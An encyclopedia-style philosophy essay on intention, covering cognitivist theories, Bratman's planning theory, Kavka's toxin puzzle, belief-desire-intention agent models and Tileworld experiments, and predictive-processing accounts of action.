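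Fernandes adapts a case of Langton's in which a boy called Carlo wonders what Santa will bring him. Every year he gets whatever he believes he will get, because his mother finds out what he expects and buys it. Even if Carlo knows how this works, that does not seem to justify him in concluding that he will get, say, a toy bear.

Another of Langton's examples, which Holton reports, raises the question of whether people can form such beliefs at all. A box contains a square of card that has whatever colour you believe it to have. Knowing this does not help you work out whether the card is red or blue. In *Epistemic freedom revisited* (2018), Gregory Antill explains why by separating the aim of acquiring a true belief from the aim of believing what is true. You can be sure, without having established anything about the card's colour, that whatever you come to believe about it will be true.

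Velleman can reply that people need evidence for a belief only while they hold it, and that Tamsin will have evidence by then. This may answer the charge that her belief is irrational once she has it, but it does not explain how she goes from having no view to believing that she will go to bed, rather than believing that she will read. Her evidence supports neither belief, so something else has to select one. In Velleman's theory a desire does this, and he does not reduce desires to predictions.

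A related objection is that an intention has to prescribe an action before it can predict it. A customer who tells a waiter "I'll have the salad" both orders the salad and predicts what she will eat, and the prediction is reasonable only because her words are also an order. Velleman can fairly answer that she made only one statement, and that a single mental state could likewise both prescribe and predict. The objection therefore shows that choosing is different from forecasting and that the forecast depends on the choice, but it does not prove that an intention contains two states.

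### Practical reasoning that ends in belief

Setiya, like Marušić and Schwenkler, holds that we choose through practical reasoning and that an intention is the belief that concludes this reasoning. On his account, one believes that one will act because of that very belief.

Setiya allows that people can act intentionally without being sure of success. *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu, 2013) quotes him as saying that someone who is doing something intentionally either believes that he is doing it or is more confident of it than he would otherwise be. If neither is true, he must be doing it by doing other things that meet this condition. A basketball player who tries a difficult shot therefore need not believe that she will score.

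Marušić and Schwenkler support their version with an ordinary case. A friend asks Daniel whether he will be at a wedding, because she would like to share a hotel room. This is a factual question about the future, but Daniel answers it by considering how much he would enjoy the wedding and what the journey would cost, not by looking for evidence of how likely he is to go. They think the simplest explanation is that his decision to go is his belief that he will go. They concede that other theories could explain this too, for example that he infers the belief from his decision.

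They also reply to the charge of wishful thinking. They use Velleman's distinction between accepting something in order to reflect the truth and accepting it in order to create the truth. Only the first needs evidence that the thing will happen anyway. Daniel believes something he can make true, and he believes it because he thinks it worth making true. They deny that this is a leap of faith, because he is committed to making his belief true and does not rely on the belief to fulfil itself.

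Sarah Paul, a critic of cognitivism, thinks that people in Daniel's position notice that they have decided to go and infer that they will. How good this inference is depends on how reliably they carry out their decisions, which explains why Daniel should be less confident if he often cancels at the last minute. Marušić and Schwenkler's account better fits the experience of deciding, since people rarely seem to consult their record before saying what they will do. But even if Marušić and Schwenkler are right, predicting outcomes is not enough to produce a decision.

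Their account also has to separate what people intend from what they merely foresee. Petra believes that she will fly to Paris and that her flight will contribute to global warming, but she intends only the flight. Marušić and Schwenkler say that she holds the first belief because she thinks the trip worthwhile and the second because of evidence about aircraft. But she may have considered the pollution when deciding whether the trip was worthwhile, so both beliefs seem to come from the same reasoning. They answer that only intended actions belong to her order of means and ends. She will buy a ticket because she is flying to Paris, and she will pollute because she is flying to Paris, but "because" gives a purpose in the first case and a cause in the second. This answer seems good, and it depends on reasoning that is about purposes from the start.

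### The bookshop

Michael Bratman's best-known counterexample to cognitivism is a man who intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home. He knows he is absent-minded and tends to go into "automatic pilot" once he is on his bicycle. If he thought about whether he will stop, he would have no opinion. He seems to intend to stop without believing that he will.

Marušić and Schwenkler reply that the cyclist's intention and belief are both partial. An intention can be partial because it is weak, as when Annie intends to go to a party but may end up watching Netflix. It can also be partial because it is conditional. If Petra fears an airline strike, her intention to fly to Paris is a belief that she will fly if there is no strike, which is why she will not pay for a hotel she cannot cancel. In the same way, the cyclist believes he will stop at the bookshop if his mind does not wander. Holton similarly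 suggests that an uncertain intention goes with an uncertain belief.

This reply works well for the strike, an outside event that Petra can name and plan for, but less well when the condition is the agent's own success. Marušić and Schwenkler say that a basketball player who is not sure of making a free throw intends to make it on condition that he does not shoot it wrongly. But believing that he will score unless he shoots wrongly is close to believing that he will score unless he misses, which somebody with no intention of scoring could also believe. The bookshop case therefore counts against the claim that intending always requires a confident prediction of success.

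Marušić and Schwenkler argue against Bratman from his own theory, which requires a person's intentions and beliefs to fit into one consistent picture of the future. They note that someone can rationally imagine rain while believing that it is sunny, because what is imagined does not have to be true. They infer that if intentions must be consistent with beliefs, then intentions, like beliefs, are supposed to be true. The inference is not compelling, because a shopping list must fit the shopper's budget to be useful, yet it is not a forecast of what she will buy.

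### Ratoff's radical cognitivism

Velleman treats desires as a separate kind of mental state, and Setiya, like Marušić and Schwenkler, treats practical reasoning as a separate kind of reasoning. In *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason*, Ratoff (2023) tries to do without either. He holds that intentions and desires are beliefs, that reasons for acting are a kind of evidence, and that people who deliberate are trying to work out what they will do. He argues that this theory is simpler because it needs only one kind of mental state and one set of norms. He also cites the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of the brain, which seems to lead to the same conclusion.

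Ratoff sees no obvious reason why a decision could not be a prediction. Someone may predict that he will retire one day because retirement brings leisure and he tends to do things that bring leisure. He has considered what retiring would lead to and concluded, from evidence alone, that he will do it. Ratoff thinks ordinary decisions work in a similar way.

1. A lifetime of experience tells you which outcomes you and other people pursue for their own sake, such as your own well-being. From evidence of this kind you predict what you will now do. At midday, you predict that you will eat a burrito.
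2. You ask what would be the most likely cause of your eating one. The answer is that you walk to a food truck, buy a burrito and bite into it, so you infer that you will do these things.
3. The most likely cause of those actions is that your muscles contract in a certain order. Without being aware of it, you predict that they are about to do so.
4. This last prediction causes your muscles to contract, and you set off for the truck.

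You reason as if you had already observed yourself eating and were working out how it came about. Choosing means to an end is then the same sort of inference as explaining why the grass is wet. (If two means seem equally likely, Ratoff suggests, some difference between them always makes one likelier after all.)

The theory offers an answer to the example of the two roads. The courier and the traveller make the same predictions about the roads, but they would have different evidence about themselves. The courier has a record of saving time, and the traveller has a record of catching trains. Their goals would differ because they predict that they will pursue different things.

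This answer has trouble explaining how a record of pursuing ends begins, because an infant has no past pursuits to generalise from. Ratoff says that an instinctive disposition to learn from experience ultimately moves people, and he counts other people's conduct as part of the evidence. But an infant who watched adults eat would also see them fall over, and she would still need some reason to expect that she will pursue food rather than falling. It is simpler to suppose that she wants food before she has any evidence about herself.

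### The scientist, the actor and the joke

Predicting that your muscles will contract does not usually make them contract. Ratoff describes an evil scientist who stimulates the muscles in your arm so that it jerks. When you see him getting ready to do it again, you predict that your muscles are about to contract. On the theory as it stands, this prediction should be enough to move your arm, and you would be moving it intentionally.

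Ratoff replies that a prediction moves your muscles only if you predict that they will contract because of that very prediction. When you predict the scientist's next jolt, you expect the jolt to move your arm, so your prediction doesn't meet this condition.

Bratman's example of a pessimistic actor shows that believing you will do something because of that very belief is not enough for an intention. The actor believes that this belief will make him stumble over his lines, but he intends to say them properly. Ratoff points out that the actor does not expect to work out how to stumble. Ratoff therefore defines an intention as a belief that you will do something intentionally because that same belief puts you under rational pressure to do it.

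He explains the pressure with another example. You are at a party and want to tell a risqué joke. You believe that you will tell it, and also that you will tell it only if you start planning how. You have to either give up one of these beliefs or start planning. If you have good evidence for both, starting to plan disturbs your beliefs least. Your planning ends in predictions about your muscles, and these predictions make you speak.

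You also believe that you will offend the host, but you do not intend to. On Ratoff's account, this is because you would offend him whether or not you expected to, and you do not have to plan how. The belief puts no pressure on you to do anything. His theory is right about this case and distinguishes the two beliefs by what they are about, whereas Marušić and Schwenkler have to look at the reasoning behind them.

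The account of rational pressure is less secure. If you believe that you will tell the joke, and that you will tell it only if you start planning now, it follows that you will start planning now. But you can accept this further prediction without planning anything. An observer who then noticed that you were not planning would become less confident that you would tell the joke, but if you intended to tell it and noticed the same thing, you would start to plan.

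Ratoff's answer works only if you have better evidence that you will tell the joke than that you will not plan it. People who reliably do what they set out to do may have such evidence. Professor Procrastinate has strong evidence that he will not write his review, so he should apparently drop the prediction that he will. Yet people with records like his do form intentions, and sometimes act on them. Ratoff leaves weakness of will to a separate paper.

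### Causing an action in the right way

Ratoff's definition also relies on the idea that an intention must cause an action in the right way, though Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is. Instead of Davidson's climber, Ratoff uses the example of a man who shoots at someone and misses, but whose shot makes a herd of wild pigs trample the victim to death. The man has not killed his victim intentionally, because the death did not happen as he planned.

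A critic could suspect that "in the right way" just means "by way of a decision". Ratoff can answer that an action is intentional if it results from planning and happens as planned. Planning means inferring the causes of an action one has predicted, and it leads to action if completed. This account doesn't mention a decision, so it is not circular. But the state it describes makes people look for means and then guides their movements, which is much of what a decision is normally thought to do. Ratoff could accept this, because he wants to show that intentions are beliefs and doesn't deny that they exist.

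It remains doubtful whether evidence alone can put someone in that state. Ratoff considers a reliable seer who tells you that you will kill your father, and that your believing this will cause you to do it in the right way. If you believed her, you would have exactly the belief that he identifies with an intention, but nobody starts to intend a murder just because a seer foretells it.

He replies that you could not rationally believe her. You know from experience that people pursue things either as ends or as means to ends. No one, including you, would kill your father for its own sake, and you have not inferred that you will kill him from some other end that it would serve. You can rationally believe only that some other belief, which you will form later, will lead you to kill him, and believing that is mere foresight.

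The reply depends on the seer predicting a crime. Suppose she says instead that you will help a neighbour this afternoon for the neighbour's own sake, and that believing this will lead you to do it by making you plan. You have often helped people for their own sake, so you could rationally believe her. By Ratoff's definition, you would then intend to help, even if your back hurts and you are still wondering whether to. To avoid this result, he would have to say that evidence from your own past can produce an intention but evidence from a seer cannot. It is hard to see why they would differ if both are just evidence about what you will do. The natural explanation is that you have not yet decided to help. Ratoff's theory seems to need a decision to handle this case, and its clause about causing an action in the right way does not add one.

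### Clark's middle view

Clark holds that intending to do something entails believing that one will do it, but that the intention is not the belief and does not contain it. He compares this to a planet, which must orbit a star to count as a planet but does not contain the star. One of his reasons for distinguishing the two is that intentions cannot be false. If you think you will sleep in the parlour and end up in the attic, your thought was false. If you intended to sleep in the parlour, you did not do what you intended, but it would be odd to call your intention false.

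Clark also argues that someone can have the belief without the intention. Paul describes Anna Karenina deciding to end her love affair because of what it is doing to her reputation and her children. Anyone who understood her passion for her lover and her loathing of her husband would see that she was never going to try. Clark thinks Anna believes she will leave her lover but does not intend to. Marušić and Schwenkler reply that she does not really believe it either, since she probably would not tell her lover that she will leave him and does not plan around it. Clark answers that she shows no sign of uncertainty. He compares her with a law student who skips his classes to play the guitar. The student's conduct suggests he does not want to be a lawyer, but he may still believe that he does.

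On Clark's view, Anna lacks a state of being headed towards the action. Grice thought that people infer what they will do from a state of this general kind, which he called willing. Clark objects with the case of an employee who longs to tell off his boss. The employee needs the job and has no intention of speaking out, but he knows that his self-control will fail sooner or later. He infers from his desire that he will scold his boss, but he foresees this without intending it.

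Clark calls an answer to a question receptive when people give it in trying to find out what is true, and directive when they give it in trying to make something true. He thinks the employee has only a receptive answer to the question of whether he will scold his boss. Bratman's cyclist has no receptive answer to whether he will stop at the bookshop, because he does not know whether he will remember it, but his directive answer is that he will stop. Clark counts this answer as a belief because the cyclist will have been wrong if he rides past.

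Paul objects that such a belief is unsupported unless the agent infers it from evidence. Clark replies that the cyclist's reasons for stopping at the bookshop can support a directive answer without evidence that he will stop. This explains why the cyclist is not simply being careless with the facts. But if he can reasonably hold a belief while having no idea whether it will come true, that belief does not need evidence in the way a prediction does. Clark can keep the rule that intending entails believing only by counting as a belief something that is not a prediction.

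## Intention as a commitment distinct from belief and desire

Clark does not count belief as part of an intention, but he holds that people who intend to do something must believe that they will do it. Bratman does not require this belief. He thinks it is irrational to intend something while believing that you will not do it, but not to intend it while having no view on whether you will. His planning theory, set out in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), explains intention by what it does between deciding and acting.

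Bratman compares wanting to play basketball this afternoon with intending to play it. The desire is only one influence on what you will do, and a desire to stay home and read may outweigh it. Once you intend to play, you normally treat the matter as settled and play when the time comes, unless something makes you reconsider.

An intention also affects a person's reasoning before she acts. Once the courier has settled on the fast road, she works out the details, such as when to set off. If a friend who lives on the slow road asks her for a lift at that hour, she turns him down without considering how much she would enjoy his company, because the detour does not fit her plan. She can leave many details open at first. Bratman thinks people normally adopt partial plans and fill them in as they go.

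According to Bratman, people need intentions because they have limited time to think and have to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. If the courier waited until she reached the fork to compare the roads, she would have only a few seconds to do it. Deciding in advance gives her time to think and lets her sister rely on her arriving at noon. An agent who could compare every option instantly would have less use for plans.

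Velleman objects in "What Good Is a Will?" (2007) that these benefits do not explain all the intentions in Bratman's theory. Bratman holds that every intentional action involves an intention, including spur-of-the-moment actions. But an intention formed at the moment of acting comes too late to help with planning. Even when people have time to plan, they may gain nothing by deciding early. Velleman's example is a voter who has good reason to start thinking about the candidates before election day, but no need to settle on one before she enters the booth. The objection seems right about these cases. Bratman's theory still explains well why people have plans, but it explains less well why every intentional action should involve a commitment.

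### Aiming at two targets

Bratman also denies that people must intend everything they do intentionally. In his example, an ambidextrous man plays two video games at once, one with each hand. In each game he tries to guide a missile into a target, and either target earns the same reward. The games are linked so that he cannot hit both targets. If he is about to hit both, both games shut down and he hits neither. He knows this, but thinks that playing both games still gives him the best chance of a reward.

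He could be right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose he would have a 30% chance of hitting the target if he played only one game, and a 25% chance in each if he played both, with the two independent. Playing both would give him a 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 37.5%, chance of hitting exactly one target.

Bratman describes a man playing a game who tries to hit each of two targets, knowing he cannot hit both. If he hits the first target in just the way he was trying to, he hits it intentionally. But if that means he intended to hit it, he must also have intended to hit the second, because he treated the two alike. He would then have had two intentions that he knew he could not both carry out, which would be irrational. Yet the way he plays is not irrational. Bratman concludes that the man intended to hit neither target in particular, though he wanted to hit each and let that desire guide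 his hands. He did intend something, such as to try for each target.

Hugh McCann replied in 1991 that the player does intend to hit both targets, and that it can be reasonable to break the rule against conflicting intentions when doing so improves one's chances. If McCann is right, the case is no longer an example of someone doing something intentionally without intending to do it. But he then has to explain why the courier cannot keep her options open by intending to take both roads. Bratman can say that, unlike the player, she has a decision to make.

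### Where the demand for consistency comes from

Harman held that plans must be consistent because beliefs must be. Bratman objects that this explanation works only if people always believe they will do what they intend to do. The absent-minded cyclist intends to stop at the bookshop without believing that he will. If he also intended to ride straight home, knowing that he could not do both, something would be wrong with his plans even if he had no opinion about which he would do. A weaker belief, that he may do what he intends, would not explain the problem, because he can consistently believe that he may stop and that he may ride straight home.

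Bratman also objects that people can be mistaken about what they intend. Suppose you intend to catch an early train, know that you must set an alarm, and wrongly believe that you already intend to set one. Your beliefs are consistent, but your plan lacks a necessary step. This objection is less persuasive against Setiya, who identifies the intention with the belief and could deny that the mistake is possible. The cyclist argument does not have this weakness.

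Bratman himself argues that plans should be consistent because people make them intending to carry them all out. The courier cannot coordinate her day around two appointments if keeping one means missing the other. A critic can accept that consistent planning is a useful habit and still ask what is irrational about a single lapse that does no harm. In later work, Bratman answered that people whose intentions conflict have no settled view of what to do and so fail, on that matter, to govern their own lives. This gives a second practical reason for consistency, but it will persuade only those who care about governing their own lives.

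### Picking and choosing

Planning theory starts once a person has settled what to do, but evaluating the options does not always settle it. The traditional example is Buridan's ass, a donkey that starves between two equally good piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. In "Picking and Choosing" (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser say that people choose when their preferences explain what they select, and pick when they are indifferent between the options but would rather have either than neither. For example, a shopper picks one of many identical tins of soup, and the courier picks a road when both average 35 minutes. If the courier tossed a coin, she would still have to pick which road to assign to heads.

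Selecting takes more than evaluating, even if perfect ties never occur. The shopper may reach for one tin because it is slightly nearer. But she doesn't think the nearer tin is better, so its position causes her selection without being part of her evaluation. Selecting may not take much more than evaluating, since random activity in her nervous system could also break the tie.

People's behaviour after they pick an option is better evidence for commitment. In *Intention beyond desire*, Cheng et al. (2023) asked people to navigate towards either of two equally desirable destinations in a simple computer game, and compared them with a simulated agent that acted only to maximise expected utility. Unlike the simulated agent, people tended to keep going towards the destination they had started for, even when an unexpected disruption had made the other a better choice. This counts against the view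 that people just follow their strongest current desire.

Persistence is weaker evidence for Bratman's particular theory, because it could have another source. Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025), in *Building momentum*, explain it by momentum, a quantity that builds up as people receive reinforcement on the way to a goal. In their model, momentum keeps people committed to the goal even after conditions have shifted. This lowered performance in the experiment but could help in everyday life. Momentum grows with progress, whereas an intention is supposed to resist reconsideration as soon as someone forms it. An experiment could separate the two by disrupting people just after they had decided, before they had made any progress.

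Many hard choices are not between equally good options. A slightly higher offer from a law firm will probably not settle the question for someone who cannot say whether law or music would be the better career, though it would if the two careers were exactly equal. In "The Act of Choice" (2006), Holton argues that people need to choose because they often cannot judge which option is best. On his account, choosing is an act, earlier beliefs and desires do not settle its outcome, and people who have asked themselves what to do usually have to choose before they act. They may not judge their chosen option best until afterwards, if at all.

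Holton does not think such choices are arbitrary, since people may respond to things they cannot put into words. In an experiment that Antoine Bechara and colleagues published in 1997, people drew cards from four decks, and many began to favour the two better decks before they could explain why. But in 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked players more detailed questions and found that they usually knew which decks were better by the time they favoured them. It is therefore uncertain how often people choose an option before judging it to be better. Holton's view does not depend on the experiment, because people plainly choose careers without having ranked them.

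### Control over a decision

If no earlier judgement fixes what people decide, it is hard to see how they control the decision. *Deciding as Intentional Action* (Shepherd, 2014) illustrates the problem with two things the basketball player Magic Johnson did at the end of a game in 1987. With six seconds left, he had an open shot and decided not to take it. Four seconds later, he made a hook shot from closer to the basket. His intention to make a hook shot specified what would count as success, so it could guide his movements. But when he was deciding whether to take the earlier shot, he intended only to decide what to do, and that intention could not guide him towards either option.

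Someone who intends to do whatever is best still has to find out what is best. Deliberating can also change what people want, as when they picture an option and notice that it disgusts them. Considerations like these have led some philosophers to deny that deciding is an action. Galen Strawson suggests that most decisions are a kind of rational reflex, and Wayne Wu suggests that people control their deliberation but the decision follows automatically.

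Shepherd answers that deliberation is a skill, and that deciding is part of exercising it. He compares it with improvised dancing. A dancer called Sue swivels her hips intentionally without having planned to do so at that moment, because her intention to dance and her attention to the music guide the movements she has practised. People who deliberate have also practised mental operations, such as imagining, comparing and forming an intention. They can form an intention when they notice that it is time to, either because they have found a good enough reason or because they have to act. The decision gets its content from the plan they are attending to at that moment.

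This explains how a decision can be more than a reflex even though nobody intends it in advance. Strawson or Wu could accept most of the explanation but say that people control where they direct their attention, while the last step just happens to them. The disagreement matters more for responsibility than for whether a decision is a prediction. On either view, Johnson forms a new intention by considering what to do rather than by forecasting what he will do.

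### The toxin puzzle

If people can form an intention whenever they choose, they should be able to form one for a reward. Gregory Kavka tested this with a thought experiment in "The Toxin Puzzle" (1983). A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a reliable brain scanner detects the intention, the money will be in your bank account tomorrow morning. You may then decide not to drink the toxin and still keep the money. You may not hypnotise yourself or arrange an extra incentive to drink, such as a bet.

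Kavka thinks you would find it very hard to earn the money. You know tonight that by tomorrow afternoon you will already have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will only make you ill. Because you know you will have no reason to drink it, you cannot really intend to. Kavka compares this to belief, since you cannot believe something just because someone offers to pay you for it. The reward is a reason to have the intention, but intentions depend on reasons for acting, just as beliefs depend on evidence.

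In "Assure and Threaten" (1994), David Gauthier argues that you can intend to drink the toxin and should then drink it. He holds that people should judge a plan as a whole and carry it out if doing so leaves them better off than if they had never adopted it. Suppose the money is worth 100 to you and a day's illness is worth -5. Intending to drink and then drinking is worth 95, while never forming the intention is worth 0. Getting the money without drinking would be worth 100, but Gauthier thinks you cannot plan on that, because planning not to drink means not having the intention. By the same test, you should not carry out a failed threat if doing so would leave you worse off than if you had never made it.

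Bratman agrees with Kavka about the toxin. In "Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention" (1998), he argues that tomorrow afternoon you can control only what you do from then on. By then you can no longer affect whether you get the money, so drinking would only leave you 5 worse off. Since you can foresee this tonight, you cannot rationally intend to drink.

Bratman still has to explain why people should ever stick to a plan they would now prefer to drop. His example is a pianist who has dinner with a friend before performing each night. The pianist plans to drink only one glass of wine, because a second would spoil his playing, but at dinner he would rather have a second. On Bratman's account, he will later regret it if he drinks the second glass and be glad if he keeps to his plan. Someone who drinks the toxin will have no such reason to be glad, since he would have kept the money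 anyway. Bratman thinks this difference makes it reasonable for the pianist to keep to his plan, but not for someone to keep to a plan to drink the toxin.

Gauthier can point out that people who accept his advice become rich and those who accept Bratman's do not. But this does not show that drinking is reasonable, because the billionaire is rewarding a willingness to do something pointless. *How can intentions make actions rational* (Mintoff, 2022) defends an answer closer to Gauthier's, using a milder case from Howard Sobel. Someone will give you a nickel if you now intend to hand over a pencil later, whether or not you actually do. Mintoff thinks a rational person could form this intention. Since rational people do not intend to do irrational things, he infers that the intention itself must have made it rational to hand over the pencil.

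The pencil case is persuasive partly because handing over a pencil is a very small loss. People have good reason not to keep reconsidering trivial plans, and a planning theorist can say so without concluding that an intention can make it reasonable to poison oneself. The puzzle shows that neither wanting to have an intention nor predicting that having it would be rewarded is enough to produce it, but it doesn't show that an intention is something other than a belief. Marušić and Schwenkler hold that intending to drink would be a belief based on reasons for drinking, so they too can say that you have no such reasons.

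### Commitment as part of a program

Computer scientists took up Bratman's theory because their programs also had to act before they could consider every option. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, described intention by specifying the conditions under which an agent may drop a goal. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, restate the definition in a slightly different form. An agent has a persistent goal that p, for a reason q, if the following are all true:

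- The agent believes that p is not yet true.
- The agent wants p to be true at some point.
- The agent will continue to want this until it believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q no longer holds.

An agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal of having done that action while believing throughout that it was doing it. The belief requirement excludes doing the action by accident. If the goal doesn't depend on some further condition, such as the agent's reason for having it, the agent is "fanatically" committed, because it can drop the goal only when it believes that it has succeeded or never will.

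On this definition, intention consists of goals and beliefs that last in a certain pattern, so it is not a third basic state alongside belief and desire. This is a serious alternative to Bratman's view because it accepts that commitment matters but explains it in terms of those goals and beliefs. Munindar Singh later showed that the original theory contained inconsistencies and allowed some absurd results.

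The definition does show why an agent that can predict its own success must be careful about when it drops a goal. *The little nell problem* (Thomason, 2018) discusses a difficulty that Drew McDermott raised in 1982. Someone has tied Nell to a railway track, and Dudley forms a plan to rescue her. Because the plan is good, he predicts that she will be safe. He then reasons that she doesn't need rescuing, so he drops the plan and the train hits her. His mistake is to abandon his intention because of a prediction that depends on it. Under the definition in Levesque and colleagues, he keeps the goal until he believes that Nell is already safe.

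Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat intention as a basic state rather than defining it in terms of other states. Their belief-desire-intention (BDI) model represents the future as a tree whose branches are the actions open to the agent, and uses several trees when the agent is unsure what the world is like. The agent's beliefs determine which trees it considers possible. Its goals are the branches of those trees that it wants to pursue, and its intentions are the ones among these that it has committed itself to. An agent can therefore intend to have a tooth filled and believe that this will hurt without intending the pain.

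Rao and Georgeff (2013), in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, show how an agent can use ordinary decision theory to form intentions. Phil, a member of the US House of Representatives, can keep his seat, run for the Senate or retire. He values winning a Senate seat at 300, keeping his House seat at 200 and losing the Senate race at 100. He is sure to keep his House seat if he runs for it, so running for the Senate has the higher expected value only if his chance of winning is above 50%. He can also commission a poll first, which has a 42% chance of favouring a Senate run. He believes he could retire but does not want to. He calculates which of the remaining options are best and then, in a separate step, commits himself to them. That commitment is his intention.

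*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) gives a practical reason for storing an agent's current plan. Its example is OASIS, a program on trial at Sydney airport that calculated landing times for incoming aircraft. The wind could change while the program was calculating a landing sequence or while pilots were following it. Recalculating after every change could use up the time the program needed for directing the aircraft, but if it never recalculated, it could hold pilots to a sequence that no longer worked. The program therefore needed a record of its current plan and a rule for when to reconsider it.

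Rao and Georgeff define three such rules. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also drops an intention when it no longer believes success is possible. An open-minded agent keeps an intention only as long as the outcome is still one of its goals. Suppose the traveller is driving to the station to visit a friend. Under each rule, he would respond to bad news as follows.

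| Commitment | All trains are cancelled | The friend calls off the visit |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Drives on | Drives on |
| Single-minded | Turns back | Drives on |
| Open-minded | Turns back | Turns back |

Under Rao and Georgeff's rules, an agent cannot act intentionally if several actions are open to it and it has not chosen between them. They suggest either treating deliberation as a further action that the agent can choose, or letting the agent select one of its intended actions arbitrarily. Even if a program has beliefs, goals and a way to rank outcomes, its designer still has to provide a way to choose between tied actions.

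### Bold and cautious agents

Researchers used a simulation called Tileworld to test how much commitment is useful. In *Introducing the Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) describe a robot that moves around a grid and scores points by filling holes with tiles, while holes and obstacles appear and disappear unpredictably. They suggest that the best strategy will depend on the environment.

Suppose a hole is 12 steps away and will disappear in the time it takes to walk 20 steps. A robot that walks there without stopping arrives in time. If it stops between steps to reconsider, and each pause takes as long as a step, the trip takes as long as 23 steps and the robot arrives too late. But if the hole disappears after 3 steps, a robot that never reconsiders wastes the other 9 steps.

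In "Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents" (1991), David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested agents that scored points by reaching holes, which appeared and disappeared. They varied how many steps an agent took before it reconsidered its plan. Bold agents finished their current plan first, while cautious agents reconsidered after every step. They also varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took, and measured each agent's score as a share of the points available. Bold agents did better when planning was slow, but cautious agents did better when planning was quick and the world changed rapidly, because they noticed sooner that a hole had disappeared or a better one had appeared. Agents could do better than they did on a fixed schedule by reconsidering when something relevant happened, such as the disappearance of the hole they were heading for.

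In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the test in a more complicated Tileworld, where agents also had to buy fuel, could build stockpiles and earned more for tiles that matched the shape of a hole. She compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, where a tick was the time an agent took to move one unit of distance. The most committed agent rarely reconsidered a plan before finishing it, while the least committed stopped to consider every change it noticed.

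The most committed agent did better on average at every rate of change, but the advantage was not enormous, and it grew and then shrank as the world sped up. On Pollack's scale, where higher numbers mean faster change, the difference was clearest at 20 (t = 7.00) and not statistically significant at the slowest setting, 1 (t = 1.12), or the fastest, 60 (t = 0.71). Pollack explains that in a slow world agents have time to reconsider, so commitment helps them little. As the world speeds up, agents lose more by spending time reconsidering, but committed agents also lose more by ignoring opportunities. At the fastest setting, both agents failed at nearly everything. Beyond a certain point, more commitment made no further difference.

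Persistence therefore helped most when agents had little time to reconsider but could still finish much of what they started. The cautious agents' success in Kinny and Georgeff's experiment shows that this advantage depends on how much time thinking takes. An agent that could replan instantly would lose no time by checking its plan after every step, and would have little reason to keep that plan once a better one appeared.

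## Predictive processing and the claim that predictions alone produce action

The Tileworld agents keep what they believe about the grid separate from what they are trying to do there. Some proponents of predictive processing think the brain doesn't need this separation. On their theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and can reduce a mismatch, called prediction error, in two ways. If you take an approaching fox for a dog and then see it more clearly, your brain revises its prediction. If you reach for a cup, your brain keeps the prediction that your hand is around the cup, and your hand moves until this is true. Theorists call the second process active inference, a name they also use for the whole theory. If they are right, desires and decisions could be predictions, as Ratoff's radical cognitivism requires.

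### How a prediction could move an arm

On conventional theories of movement, the motor cortex sends commands to the muscles. *Predictions not commands* (Adams, Shipp and Friston, 2012) argues that it sends predictions instead. These concern proprioception, the sense of the body's position and movement that comes from receptors in the muscles and joints. On this account, when you are about to raise your arm, your brain predicts the signals that a raised arm would send. Circuits in the spinal cord, of the same kind that produce the knee-jerk reflex, compare this prediction with the signals your arm is sending, and motor neurons contract the muscles until the two match. Your brain only has to specify what the movement will feel like, and reflexes then produce the movement.

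However, the signals from your arm are also evidence that the prediction is false, so your brain might correct the prediction instead of moving your arm. Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013) explain why it does not in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*. The brain weights each signal by its precision, an estimate of how reliable the signal is. During a movement, the brain lowers the precision of the signals that the movement affects. It therefore keeps predicting that your arm is raised despite the evidence that it isn't, and your reflexes raise the arm.

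Lower sensory precision during movement would explain why people can hardly tickle themselves. It would also explain an illusion that occurs when people try to reproduce a force they have felt. They press harder when they press directly on themselves than when they control a robot that does the pressing. Brown and colleagues simulated a brain that lowers sensory precision during movement and reproduced these results almost exactly. A rival explanation is that the brain predicts the sensations its own commands will cause and discounts them. But people also become less sensitive to an experimenter's touch up to 400 milliseconds before they start to move, and the brain cannot have predicted that touch from its commands.

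These results are good evidence that the brain dampens sensation when it moves the body. They are weaker evidence that the motor cortex sends predictions, because a brain that sent commands could do the same. Adams and colleagues add that the nerve fibres descending from the motor cortex resemble the ones they think carry predictions in the visual system. Blocking proprioception would be a more direct test. Bradshaw, Press and Davis (2026) report in *Active inference and speech motor control* that numbing people's mouths has had effects on speech ranging from negligible to significant, but that the anaesthetic probably left proprioception intact.

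Even if this account of movement is right, whether a prediction produces movement depends on more than its content. Bradshaw and colleagues hold that when you watch someone else reach for a cup, your brain makes the same predictions as when you reach for one yourself, including the proprioceptive ones. You stay still because the brain gives those predictions very little precision. Reaching and watching therefore differ in how much precision the predictions get, and the theory has to explain what sets it.

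### Desires as predictions

According to Friston's free energy principle, living things survive only by avoiding states that are improbable for their kind, such as a body temperature far from 37°C in a human. Free energy is an upper limit on how improbable a creature's sensory input is, given its model of the world, and under some simplifying assumptions it amounts to prediction error. On this view, creatures predict that they will be in the states that keep them alive, and they act to make those predictions true. A hungry rat, for example, presses a lever because it expects not to be hungry in the future and therefore expects to press. A 2020 article by Van de Cruys, Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark holds that "there is no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions" (quoted in Yon, Heyes and Press, *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*).

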